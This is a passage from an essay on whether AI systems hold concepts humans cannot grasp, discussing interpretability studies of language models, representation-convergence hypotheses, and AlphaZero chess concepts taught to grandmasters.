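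The third sign is the least reliable, because it shows only that people have failed to understand something. They may not have tried for long enough, or they may have divided up the network's activity in the wrong place. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a single direction might combine responses to rain, French and legal contracts. Such a mixture could be stable, affect the model's behaviour and fit no label, even though each ingredient was familiar. Researchers would have to try splitting a candidate into parts that together had the same effects. If they succeeded, the candidate would belong to H, but if they failed, they would be no surer than before that it belonged to X.

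It is also unclear what makes a human concept "adequate". One of the imagined xeno-representations, the "echoid", makes it more likely that words far apart in a text share some feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say the echoid can be completely described in human terms, so by their own definition it seems to belong to H. They write sometimes about concepts humans cannot have and sometimes about concepts humans merely lack, and they hope research will lead to partial translation and eventually to understanding. People a thousand years ago lacked the concept of a lepton, but humans were capable of acquiring it. A model could easily have distinctions that nobody has a concept for yet, but it would be much harder to show that nobody could ever acquire such a concept.

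### What a model is ready to say

One might hope to avoid all this by asking the model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied which of a model's internal states are connected with what it could say in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the network's activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

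The method is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a thousand texts, because a state might lead to the word "seven" in one text by accident. A state that tends to lead to "seven" across many texts is more like a readiness to say that word.

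In one test, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at a later stage of processing, "seven", although the model wrote only about the painting. In another test, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

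They then split the network's whole representation of a concept into a part made up of a few of these word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. But swapping the word parts of two concepts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in only 5 per cent.

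The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many familiar concepts take several, so the other 93 per cent does not necessarily belong to X. Much of the rest also involves human concepts. For example, when a model continued a passage in the past tense, it was using the fact that the passage was in the past, but "past" appeared in the lens only if the researchers had asked when the events took place. The lens also gives all its results as words from a vocabulary that people supplied, so it is poorly suited to finding a distinction that has no word.

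The study does help us judge whether a distinction in X would be a concept. The states the model was ready to put into words were also the ones it used in flexible reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the rest of the model's processing with the circuits in a reader's brain that adjust her posture and control her breathing. Those circuits may well draw distinctions that nobody has named, but we don't say that she has concepts of them. If most of a model's unnamed distinctions are like this, X could be large and contain no concepts.

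But this is only a possibility. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model reasons with states connected with words, but they looked only for states of that kind. Their method would probably have missed any states that the model reasons with but has no word for.

### Whether separately trained models agree

X may be small if any capable system ends up drawing much the same distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues report that Huh and colleagues have proposed something like this, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if trained for different tasks or on different kinds of data, such as text and images.

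Gröger, Wen and Brbić dispute the strongest version of the claim that models represent things similarly. They argue that the usual measures of similarity need correcting for model size. After the correction, they found much weaker evidence that models share an overall arrangement, but the same things still tended to be close neighbours in different models. Similarly, the London Underground map and an ordinary street map show the same stations next to each other, but the distances and general shape differ. The researchers call their alternative the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

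Even the strong version would not show that X is empty, because two models might agree on a distinction that no human can follow. Language models also learn largely from human writing, so they would probably share many of our concepts, and therefore resemble each other, whatever the structure of reality. A system that never learned from us would be a better test.

AlphaZero, a chess program from the company DeepMind, is such a system, since it became stronger than any human by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) still found many human chess concepts in its network. Learning to play chess well apparently leads a player to some of the distinctions that people draw. H is therefore large in AlphaZero's case, but the researchers were mostly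 looking for concepts they already had, so they would not have noticed many members of X.

### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked, starting from the program's choices instead of human labels. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and selects one. The researchers compared the selected line with rejected ones and searched for a direction in the network's activity that separated the two at every step. If a single direction did this in several positions, they treated it as a candidate concept behind all those choices.

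The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To find concepts that were new to people, they also compared each remaining candidate with patterns in the network's activity for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. They discarded 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates because the patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than those from grandmasters' games.

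The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four of the concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
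|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved one square, which weakened Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would have been lost without the pawn move. The player given this concept's puzzles solved none of four before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

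The scores are encouraging but don't establish much. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to look for surprising moves. A comparison group that studied equally surprising puzzles with no common concept would have helped to test this, but the researchers report none.

The study also cannot show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned, because the researchers had already discarded any candidate concept they could not teach to another network. But we cannot count the discarded candidates as concepts that people cannot learn either, because many of them may have been familiar ideas or accidents of a single position.

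### If a distinction can be taught

Someone who doubts that machines have concepts humans cannot grasp will say that the study supports her. If the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, those concepts were never out of human reach. Every successful lesson moves a distinction from X to H, so no lesson could show that X contains anything humans cannot grasp.

The best reply is that the grandmasters may have learned a different distinction. After studying the bishop puzzle, a player might adopt the rule of thumb that a pawn should be provoked before a piece is settled. This rule could give AlphaZero's answer in many positions without matching the distinction inside the network. Similarly, a colour-blind cook who learns to pick out ripe tomatoes by squeezing them will agree with people who judge by colour, except when a tomato is soft and green.

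Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and they say any short label would oversimplify it. So it is a serious possibility that the players improved without anyone, including the researchers, being able to say what they had learned.

An experimenter could then look for positions where the rule of thumb and AlphaZero's internal state give different answers. If the grandmaster's judgments kept matching AlphaZero's internal state in these positions, even when she could not say why, it would be hard to deny that she had learned the distinction. If she followed the rule of thumb instead, she might be unable to learn the distinction, or she might just need better lessons.

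A failed lesson would be just as hard to interpret, because a player might have every concept she needs and still lose track when the plan is too long, like the child who couldn't follow a mate in four. AlphaZero's advantage may often be its ability to follow longer plans. Schut and colleagues say that the new ideas often combine known chess concepts in ways that break with human principles, and the bishop manoeuvre is an example.

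### If it cannot be taught

Suppose researchers find a state with all three signs, and no human learns the distinction it marks despite years of good teaching. The researchers would still have to show that the state was a concept. Engineers might find a state in a robot's balance program and make the robot fall over by altering it, yet be unable to put into words what the state distinguishes. That state would show all three signs, but we would have no more reason to credit the robot with a concept than to credit a cyclist with concepts of what her inner ear is doing.

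Chalmers distinguishes a representation, which has to stand for something, from a mere pattern of activity, but he allows that even a thermostat has representations. A concept, on Evans's and Camp's accounts, must also be a reusable part of thoughts, and on McDowell's it must belong to a subject who can treat things as reasons.

AlphaZero's distinctions don't seem to meet any of these further conditions. It uses them to choose moves, but there is no evidence that it can wonder whether a position has a certain feature or suppose that it does for the sake of argument. Schut and colleagues call these distinctions concepts because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another agent can learn and use. That definition suits their purpose, but it also covers the skill of riding a bicycle. If AlphaZero has only a skill, the first thinker to have a concept of what it found may have been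 a grandmaster who studied the puzzles.

A defender of xeno-representations can answer with criteria for concepts that don't mention human beings. Suppose researchers find an unnamed state in a language model and call it "zeb". The model applies zeb to new cases, represents some things as not zeb, and combines zeb with "frozen" or "expensive" to reach conclusions it couldn't reach from either alone. When it gets evidence that something isn't zeb, it gives up the conclusions that depended on that thing being zeb. Pierucci and colleagues propose one such test, which checks whether an operation that combines two representations into a third still works in contexts that weren't used to find it. If zeb passed such tests, it would play the same role in the model's reasoning as "frozen" does. It would then be arbitrary to call "frozen" a concept but not zeb, just because humans have the first and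 cannot learn the second.

The defender can add that other machines might learn zeb, as AlphaZero's earlier version learned from the later one. In the case of the untranslatable visitor, a second visitor that answered the first would have been some evidence of speech. But a network can also learn a mere skill from another network, so learning zeb this way would not by itself show that it is a concept. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which programs trained to cooperate developed their own signals. Kottur and colleagues found that such signals could work almost perfectly for the programs while people had great difficulty interpreting them. However, the signals were not built from parts with meanings of their own, so people's difficulty interpreting them is no evidence of concepts beyond us.

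The case for zeb is better than this because it depends on how zeb combines with other things, but to establish that, researchers would have to trace its connections with concepts they already understand. Suppose the model receives signals from an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors that responds to chemicals differently from a human nose. It classifies some bottles of milk as zeb, and they all turn sour within two days unless somebody chills them. It reclassifies a bottle when a second reading differs from the first. We would then know something about what follows from a bottle's being zeb and what counts against it, even if nobody could see what the zeb bottles had in common.

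In that case we would partly understand zeb, just as we could talk with Nagel's higher beings about the lake while missing much of what they knew. A distinction with no such connections might also be a concept, but we would have no evidence that it was one. Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples, so nobody can yet say which description would fit a real member of X.
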